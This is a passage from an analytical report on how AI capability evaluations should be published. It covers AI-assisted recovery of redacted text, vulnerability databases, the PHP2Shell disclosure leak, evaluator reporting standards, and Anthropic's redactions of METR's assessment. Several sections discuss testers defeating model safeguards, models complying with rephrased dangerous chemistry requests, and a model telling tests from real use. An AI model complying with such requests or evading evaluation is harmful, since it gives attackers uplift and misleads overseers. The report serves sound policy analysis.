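How much an attacker gains from AI also depends on what they already know. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of people who can use knowledge that they couldn't have discovered. These biology and weapons trials aren't a good guide to reports about hacking, because physical skill is less of an obstacle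 there and AI systems can find software flaws themselves.

### AI and redacted documents

Governments often publish sensitive documents with the secret passages blacked out. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) warned that AI would help foreign intelligence services guess the missing text. Klein, who had chaired the US government's Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, generally favours more openness about intelligence work.

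He notes that language models learn to predict text from its context, and that a redacted document provides a great deal of context. The size of a black box also shows roughly how long the missing text is. An adversary could also train a model on leaked, stolen and officially released documents, so that it learns habits that officials don't know they have. The model could then search for patterns across far more releases than a small team of analysts could read. Most of its guesses might be wrong, but analysts could follow up the few that looked promising.

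Klein also pointed out that a document safe against today's models may not be safe against next year's. Agencies can't easily take back what they published, so each improvement in AI gives adversaries another chance to examine every old release. The same is true of capability reports, which often stay online for years.

He thought releasing much less would damage public trust too much. He wanted agencies to use AI to try to recover the redacted text in their own documents before releasing them, and to consider replacing black redaction boxes with short descriptions in brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. A bracketed description hides the length of the missing text, but it can't protect a fact that the rest of the document reveals, as the exact score in report 3 revealed Model M.

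*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests how well AI models redact text. The researchers listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 individual, corporate and government texts. They then had AI models redact the texts and checked which statements a reader could still infer. More advanced models were better at removing sensitive information, but preserving the harmless information remained difficult. Defenders would lose some of that harmless information if publishers relied on AI to redact capability reports.

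Another method has AI write many possible versions of the missing text. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) proposes measuring how many plausible versions there are and how much they differ, since a redaction hides more when many different answers fit. The publisher of report 3 could do something similar before releasing it, by asking an AI system with web access which models the report might describe. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which a Claude model tries to restore the missing words and the researchers count how many it gets right.

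These methods examine one document at a time, and none gives the AI a store of leaked secrets to learn from, so no public experiment seems to have tested Klein's main prediction, about an adversary who combines many intelligence releases. The experiments on anonymous posts make the prediction more plausible, because they show AI matching scattered details at low cost. But a spy who guesses a redacted word may be unable to check the guess, whereas an investigator can confirm a person's identity by finding a public profile.

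### How cheap assembly changes the risk

If AI makes it easy to assemble scattered reports, a ready-made collection adds less risk, but each new report may add more. In an invented example of both effects, report 4 is already public, and an attacker wants to discover that the elicitation method in report 3 works on Model M.

| How the attacker searches | Chance of making the link without a collection | Chance with a collection | Added by the collection |
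|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| With a good AI agent | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

The collection is responsible for most of the danger from an attacker who searches by hand. If the attacker has an AI agent, however, publishing report 3 had already raised the chance from zero to 80%, before anybody made a collection. Restricting the collection would then achieve little, and the publisher of report 3 would have been much better placed to prevent the harm. Publishers can no longer assume that a link is safe because it would be tedious to find.

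Defenders also lose less when someone restricts a collection, because they can use the same AI agents to assemble reports cheaply. But a collection could still help anyone who needs a full set of reports. The success rate in the Hacker News test was 67%. If an agent had the same chance of finding each report, and each search were independent, a regulator who needed ten reports would get them all about 2% of the time, and an attacker who needed five would get them all about 14% of the time.

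No published experiment appears to have measured how much a collection of capability reports helps either attackers or defenders. Researchers could run one without using dangerous information by writing reports about imaginary AI models, like the six about Model M, and scattering them among ordinary web pages. They could give some participants the same reports in a searchable collection, and give half of each group an AI agent. They would then measure what share of each group worked out the three facts about Model M, and how long they took.

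The experiment would need more people if AI had already removed most of a collection's advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that safety trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 80% to 95% would take about 120 people in each group, which is realistic since Amazon recruited 527. Detecting a rise from 90% to 95% would take about 715 in each group.

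## Records of software flaws and their use by attackers and defenders

Software security has the longest record of what people do with public collections of dangerous information. Since 1999, companies and researchers have publicly listed flaws in widely used programs, so attackers can read about them as easily as the people who repair them. This record doesn't come from a controlled trial, but it covers far more attacks than the nuclear or chemical cases do.

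### How the databases work

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government money, gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database and has traditionally added the affected products and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to try. Companies use software that compares the database with the programs on their computers and lists what they need to fix.

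In October 2026, this system handled two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The advance notice, on the PHP team's news page *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), gave only the number of flaws, their severity (9.2 each) and when the fixes would be released. The full notice came with the fixes on October 21 and added the two identifiers, the kinds of server most at risk and the versions to install.

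The notice also listed settings that would reduce the danger for anyone who couldn't update at once, such as turning off a feature that tracks file uploads. This advice showed attackers where to look. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report from a security company that runs decoy servers, dates the first attack on that feature to a little over two hours after the scheduled release. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions, shows that people had already discussed the setting online, so the notice may not have been the attackers' source.

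### What each kind of list saves an attacker

The CVE list includes flaws that nobody has ever attacked. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. Metasploit, a free toolkit first released in 2003, contains working attack code that security teams use to test their own systems. Each of these three resources saves an attacker a different kind of work and has a rough equivalent among capability reports.

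| Collection | Work it saves an attacker | Work that remains | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of flaws (CVE) | Discovering a flaw | Choosing a useful one, writing an attack, finding a target | Searchable test scores and safeguard descriptions |
| List of exploited flaws (CISA's catalogue) | Guessing which flaws are worth the effort | Writing or obtaining an attack, finding a target that hasn't installed the fix | A list of incidents in which people misused particular models |
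| Library of attack code (Metasploit) | Writing and testing the attack | Finding an unfixed target and getting past its other defences | Tested elicitation methods, or prompts that defeat safeguards |

Much of a library's value comes from testing its entries. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, checked several screenshots of supposed PHP2Shell attacks on social media and found that the attacks worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. An attacker relying on social media would have wasted time on these attacks, which experts selecting entries for a library would have excluded.

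Experts also select the entries in CISA's catalogue, but it probably helps defenders more than attackers. It lists flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so a security team with thousands of flaws to fix can see which to fix first.

### Does disclosure lead to attacks?

Early studies found that disclosure increased attacks and sped up repairs. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from decoy computers in 2002 and 2003. When a software maker released a fix for a flaw that had been secret, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. One explanation is that attackers compared the old and new versions of the program to see what had changed.

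Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers, covering 2008 to 2011, for attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They looked for malicious files that experts had since linked to particular flaws, and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on each flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

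Secrecy therefore hadn't protected the victims of the early attacks, but it had kept the attacks rare. Disclosure may not have caused the whole increase, though. Criminals might have shared or sold the method anyway, and security companies sometimes disclose a flaw because attacks on it are growing.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) used alerts from 960 companies in 2006 and 2007 to compare ways of disclosing software flaws. Attacks began sooner and reached slightly more companies when researchers published a flaw immediately than when they first gave the software maker time to prepare. But the total number of attacks was slightly lower with immediate publication, perhaps because companies also reacted faster. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish immediately, so differences between the flaws could explain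 part of these results.

Software makers also tend to fix a flaw sooner once it is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The data came from the early 2000s, when many companies were slow to fix flaws that the public didn't know about.

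These results are now out of date because attacks start much sooner. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The security company VulnCheck reported in *State of Exploitation 2026* that it first found evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in 2025. Attacks on about 29% of them had begun on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from about 24% in 2024. The entries can't have caused those first attacks, although they may have helped later attackers.

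About 48,000 flaws received CVE entries in 2025, so the 884 exploited flaws equal less than 2% of that total. The share of that year's new flaws that attackers used within the year is even smaller, because some of the 884 were older. Both figures exclude undetected attacks. Repairs are much slower than attacks. Organisations typically take three months to fix a flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to a finding by the ratings company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

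All these studies concern the disclosure of a flaw, not the addition of a published flaw to a database. They therefore measure something closer to the risk of publishing a new capability report than to the added risk of collecting reports already published.

### When the databases fell behind

A slowdown at the National Vulnerability Database comes closer to testing the effect of a collection. In February 2024, NIST sharply reduced its analysis of new flaws. CVE entries still appeared, but without the standardised product details that many companies' software needed to match them to installed programs. By May, according to VulnCheck, NIST had not analysed 11,885 of the 12,720 flaws added since the slowdown began. The unanalysed flaws included about half of those that attackers were known to be using.

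VulnCheck counted 768 flaws first reported as exploited in 2024, 20% more than in 2023, despite the slowdown in NIST's analysis. If the database had mainly helped attackers, the slowdown might have reduced attacks. The increase is only weak evidence that attackers could manage without the analysis, because the number of published flaws also grew and more companies were reporting attacks. Missing product details are a bigger problem for a hospital, which has to check every program it runs, than for an attacker, who can test a single flaw directly on a target.

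The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it at the last moment. If the contract had lapsed, the existing entries would have remained, but companies might have begun using different names for the same new flaw. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry and began prioritising flaws that attackers were using and software that the US government used or considered critical.

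A collection of capability reports could fail defenders in a similar way. If its maintainers stopped adding reports or checking which model versions the reports described, a regulator might rely on an old ranking, while an attacker could try the newest model.

### How word of PHP2Shell leaked

PHP's developers saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but they didn't know how to attack it and couldn't agree on how to fix it without breaking other software. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. Both were auditing PHP with AI. Mowshowitz writes in *The Hackening* (2026) that several groups had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the problem.

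The PHP project publishes source code, and other organisations turn it into the packages that people install. The developers therefore gave nearly 100 companies the fix in advance, under an embargo, so that everyone could release it together.

On October 16, five days before the release, one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, later wrote that his company found the same flaw that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). Chainguard did not receive the full details until the next day.

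A hypothetical example shows why the hint mattered so much. Suppose 200 programs are common enough to be worth attacking, and only one has a severe, unfixed flaw. If a team needs six months to search a program by hand, knowing which program to search cuts the expected time from about 50 years to six months, which is still far too slow when the fix is due in five days. If an AI system can search a program in one night, the same hint cuts the expected time from about 100 nights to one, leaving four days to use the flaw.

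The example exaggerates the value of a hint in one respect. Real programs contain many undiscovered flaws, so an attacker who would settle for any of them can search without a hint. Chainguard's staff had more expertise than most attackers. Lorenc also had a reason to stress how easy the search was, since he used it to justify what his company did next.

More information leaked on October 20, when a user of the Hacker News forum posted the two identifiers and wrote that the flaws allowed a server takeover and went back to PHP 5, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The age of the flaws was a clue because it pointed to code that had survived since PHP 5. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user later said they hadn't known about the embargo. Calif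 also published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, according to the foundation's statement in Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

The PHP team moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. Chainguard published its fixed version at 07:41 that morning. Lorenc argued that other security companies had already confirmed attacks, so waiting would leave people exposed. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those companies had only seen attempts. He and the foundation objected that anyone could now study Chainguard's fixed version to find the flaw while most PHP users were still waiting for a fix.

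Amazon's decoy servers recorded several attempts between 02:00 and 08:00 that morning, but the company couldn't tell whether any would have worked on a real server. Lorenc was therefore right that people were trying to use the flaw, but these attempts don't establish that anyone had succeeded. His decision helped Chainguard's users and anyone else who could switch to its version, but increased the risk for everyone who couldn't.

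A capability report can give the same kind of hint. If it states that testers defeated a model's safeguards but leaves out how, a reader still learns that a method exists and can search for it with a good AI agent. The hint is of little use if every model's safeguards can be defeated, as AISI's tests suggest. A collection of reports could make it more useful by showing which model's safeguards took the least effort to defeat.

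### What attackers did with PHP2Shell

The first known attempt came on October 17, when someone using an anonymous connection tried to exploit the flaw on one of Amazon's decoys. The forum post can't have caused this, because it appeared three days later. Amazon couldn't establish whether the attacker had obtained leaked details or found the flaw independently. Large numbers of attempts began shortly after the fixes came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

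Few attacks are known to have succeeded. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) states that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by October 29. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a break-in at a European government body, where attackers reached password data and showed signs of using AI agents.

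The best-documented campaign broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24, after the fixes were public. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), by Dream, the security company that discovered the campaign, counts 25 servers. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group. The attackers first used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 19,000 firewalls. They narrowed these to 240 by version and country, wrote an attack specifically for them, and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control. They then concentrated on servers in a US government-affiliated network.

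FOFA is a searchable collection of facts that anyone could gather by scanning the internet, and these attackers used it to choose their targets. This is direct evidence that collecting public facts can help an attacker, but it doesn't show how much, because free tools can also run such scans. Dream also found signs that the attackers used AI models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, but there is no public evidence that they chose those models because of a capability report.

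Fear of PHP2Shell caused more visible disruption than the known attacks did. Hundreds of organisations took their websites offline as a precaution, including the port of Rotterdam, London's Metropolitan Police and Japan's largest bank, according to Reinboth's German explainer, *Die KI-Hackingwelle, verständlich erklärt*. Others spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). By December, people in the industry were debating whether they had overreacted (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

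The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle that debate. The flaws were hard to use, because an attack usually had to be adapted to a particular kind of server. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, partly credits the embargo, which largely held until the last two days and gave the biggest web hosts time to prepare. He also thought defenders had been lucky, because a flaw that was easier to use could have done much more harm with the same leaks.

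### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. These organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 others.

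This left out most of the people who would have to defend themselves once such models became common. Small software companies, most volunteer programmers, and the hospitals and local governments that run other people's software had no access. They could benefit only if a selected organisation fixed software they used and they installed the fix.

The public part of the head start lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That month, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

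PHP's experience shows that access to a powerful model may not be enough to find and fix serious software flaws. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Mythos. But the foundation credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with revealing how serious one old problem was. People then had to agree on a fix and carry it out. PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since July 1 and worked through more than 100 other reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI made possible flaws easier to find, but people still had to check each report and work on every fix.

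Telling more defenders about a flaw before it is made public protects more people but makes a leak more likely. If each defender independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with 12 defenders and 63% with 100. The PHP embargo included nearly 100 companies because excluding a company could have left its users exposed. Any scheme for coordinated disclosure of AI capabilities would involve the same tradeoff.

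### Patches and downloadable models

An embargo on a software flaw can end once most people have installed the fix, because the details are then much less dangerous. But nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model such as Model M, so a report on its weaknesses stays important until attackers have a better model or defenders have protected the targets.

A fix for PHP works against every attacker, whichever model they use, but it can be slow to reach vulnerable systems. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that the project no longer supported. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. Old flaws can therefore stay useful to attackers for years, somewhat like an old model that people can still download.

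A list of what works also helps an attacker more when there are more options to search. An attacker choosing among 48,000 new flaws a year gains a great deal from a list of the few that work. Only a handful of downloadable models are near the top at any time, and an attacker can find them in news reports or try each one in an afternoon. A ranking of models therefore saves much less searching than CISA's catalogue. A library of tested elicitation methods could save much more, because there are many methods to try.

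## How AI developers, evaluators and regulators decide what to release

A tested elicitation method can enter a public collection only after somebody publishes it. AI developers, evaluators and governments have written rules about what to publish, and most of these rules deal with one report at a time.

### Three tiers for biology reports

The most detailed rules cover biology and come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a test report by who should see them.

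| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, field of biology, outline of the methods, participants' expertise, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public tests, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed results, elicitation |
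| 3 | The developer and others responsible for reducing the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

The Forum recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard. For eight of the 18 kinds of information on its list, how widely it should be shared also depends on what the test found. For instance, evaluators would normally publish their main findings but might withhold one that confirmed a new biological threat.

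Many of the experts wanted evaluators to describe elicitation publicly, but not enough for the Forum to put it in the first tier. The Forum suggested that a public report could still say how many hours were spent on elicitation, or give a general principle such as letting the model use tools.

These tiers would have prevented part of the harm in the six-report example. The evaluator would have shared the elicitation method in report 3 only with trusted groups, so most attackers would never have learned how to get more out of Model M. This protection would not have depended on anyone noticing that the reports could be combined. Attackers would still have learned that Model M was the most capable free model, because the Forum wants evaluators to publish results on public tests in full.

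The amount of detail in a report can reveal how dangerous a model is. Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should be more open when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. A reader with many reports could then pick out the worrying models by looking for the shortest biology sections. The reader learns nothing new this way if each report states its risk level, as the Forum recommends, but the method could matter when a publisher omits that level.

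### Should a report name the weakest model?

The Forum's advice on attention hazards is to avoid drawing "undue attention" to especially vulnerable models, such as one that is very good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards. Ranking models by ability and weakness of safeguards would go directly against this advice.

The advice has an exception for models that are already publicly available. The Forum accepts that naming them may increase the hazard, but thinks it also gives outside security experts a chance to help. Elsewhere, the Forum says evaluators should not publish a model's name if their results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Model M meets both descriptions, so the guidance both allows naming it and advises against doing so. The reason for the exception is also weak for Model M, because outside experts can't repair copies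 that people have already downloaded.

The Forum's rule for releasing details of a weakness has a similar problem. Evaluators may share the details more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness or after a set time, such as 12 months, but downloaded copies of Model M will still have the weakness a year later.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in early 2025, calls on companies to report both what a model can do without safeguards and how it behaves with them. This is the pair of facts that worries the Forum. A model may seem safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm, in which case the same safeguards could fail on a stronger model. Good results with safeguards also don't show how much harm the model could do if somebody defeated them.

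The researchers tested four then-current models. They first measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough for them to answer, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
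| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The two columns together show that GPT-4o was the model that most needed better safeguards and the one an attacker should try first. Neither column shows this alone, because the first doesn't separate GPT-4o from o1 and the second doesn't show whether GPT-4o knew enough for its compliance to matter. Publishing both columns was easier to defend in this case because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could strengthen the model's safeguards for every user.

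### Guidance that starts from openness

Members of an international network of government institutes that test AI have published a series of posts on good practice. In the post on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), by Canada's industry department (ISED), the default is "to maximize transparency". It says evaluators should at least explain what a test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have a conflict of interest.

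AI developers, evaluators and regulators should consider withholding dangerous test material, such as questions and answers about making weapons, and anything learned from attacking a model that would help someone misuse it. They should also withhold some of their ordinary test questions, because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without being more capable.

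ISED and the Forum would withhold many of the same things, and both treat the public, trusted groups and the developer as separate audiences. They differ when it is unclear whether a detail is dangerous. An evaluator following the Forum would withhold the detail until there was high confidence that it was safe, while one following ISED would publish it unless there was a reason not to.

ISED also comes closest to addressing combinations of reports. When a test involves defeating safeguards, it tells evaluators to base their decision on "careful analysis of what could be inferred from the shared information". But the guidance doesn't mention reports by other publishers, so evaluators could do this analysis by rereading only their own report. The publisher of report 3 could have followed the guidance conscientiously and still missed the matching score in report 4.

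More precise reporting makes such matches easier to find. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so ISED recommends that evaluators publish that range. Rounding the score to 85% might prevent an exact match with another report, and most readers would lose little because the figure was already uncertain. But researchers replicating the test would lose some precision, so a publisher would need a reason to think the match was dangerous before rounding.

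### The STREAM standard and what companies leave out

Evaluators can't easily compare reports that omit basic facts about how a test worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It covers, for example, how many questions a test had, who or what graded the answers, which safeguards were on, and how well human experts did. The checklist assesses only the reporting, so a poor test could score well if its developer described it fully.

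Under the standard, a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that third party. Readers then know that someone without a stake in the product has seen the missing material.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the standard with three company reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight of them. The descriptions of individual tests met far fewer. Counting criteria met at least partly, the best-described test in the Gemini report met five of the 19 that applied to it, the best in the Claude report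 met 11 of 23, and one of the best in the OpenAI report met 11 of 20.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. Reed and colleagues thought companies might be leaving out details of their elicitation to avoid helping attackers or because those details were commercially valuable.

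They also found a case in which a missing detail misled readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator who collected only OpenAI's scores would have missed the improvement.

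The comparison covers three reports at one point in time, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. All three researchers had helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. They had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. More detailed reports would make the scores in a collection easier to compare. If companies also began to describe their elicitation fully, the collection would contain more of the information that attackers currently find hardest to get.

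### Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried something similar to STREAM's third-party check, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic gave METR internal data so it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the material included details of how Anthropic trains its models, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

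On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR wrote that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

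Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, since Anthropic's chief executive had called on companies in September to slow AI development. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, had said that the company didn't share everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

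METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions difficult to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to remove. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but readers couldn't see that evidence to interpret it themselves.

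Redaction on this scale was unusual for METR. In its pilot assessment of four developers earlier that year, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

A separate review shows why it matters that someone outside the company reads the full version of a risk report. Anthropic published a report on its own risks in August and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),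 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off" that the company was still assessing.

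Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He was asking for the middle tier that both the Forum and ISED describe. Their guidance recommends sharing some material with trusted government bodies but doesn't give those bodies a right to demand it.

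Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable in exchange for getting a report at all. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

### Reports that developers must send to a public office

Some rules require developers to send certain findings to a government office. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

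| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers file | A safety framework, a report on each of their most advanced models, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and other agencies | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services |
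| What developers may redact | Almost nothing in the AI Office's copy. Public summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details that threaten security or public safety, in the documents they publish | Similar details, in the safety plans they publish |
| Public records law | Applies to the Commission, with exceptions for public security and commercial interests | Doesn't apply to the filed reports | Lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records that could endanger life or safety |

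Only the European code puts full capability reports from competing companies in one office. Californian developers must publish a report on their own websites when they release a new model. If they redact anything, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as their reasons for redacting it allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The classified testing that the White House ordered in June 2026 relies on developers to volunteer their models. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic mentioned this pledge when it announced METR's access. If a developer gives a federal agency a confidential report, the agency can usually withhold it under a FOIA exemption for trade secrets and commercial information.

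### Who would check combinations?

None of these rules calls for considering what a report reveals when combined with reports from other publishers. The US classification order addresses this for compilations of government information, but it usually doesn't cover developers' reports.

The AI Office seems the obvious candidate to check combinations of reports because it can compare unredacted reports from several companies, but it would also have to search public sources. Only developers file reports under the code, so in the six-report example the office would receive only report 5. The reports with the matching scores came from an independent evaluator. The office would therefore also need some way to influence evaluators who don't answer to it.

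California law gives the state's emergency office a narrower duty. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of safety incidents each year, leaving out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. To do this properly, its staff would have to consider what readers already know. Few companies are large enough for all of the law's duties to apply, so readers might be able to match an unusual detail in the summary to an incident that one of these companies had described in a system card.

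Publishers could do some of this work themselves by searching for earlier reports that share a score, a date or a description, as the publisher of report 3 could have done with report 4. A publisher that found a match would have to delay a useful finding or make it less specific because of somebody else's report. Two publishers preparing reports at the same time would not find each other's. Members of ISED's network could reduce this last risk by showing one another their drafts, but that would not cover company reports.

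### Christiano's case for sharing more

Rules about what to release have to cover cases where the risk is unclear. In July 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that withholding information about what AI systems can do was more dangerous than sharing it. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, but spoke only for himself. The team was cautious at the time, and its account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude, published around then, left out transcripts and details of the agents it had tested.

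Christiano wanted evaluators to share test tasks, results, accounts of what models did well and badly, and even small improvements in AI agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. He thought developers who underestimated their models would spend too little on precautions, such as security against theft, and that even careful developers could fail if they wrongly believed, for instance, that a model couldn't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to act mainly in response to what AI could do. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

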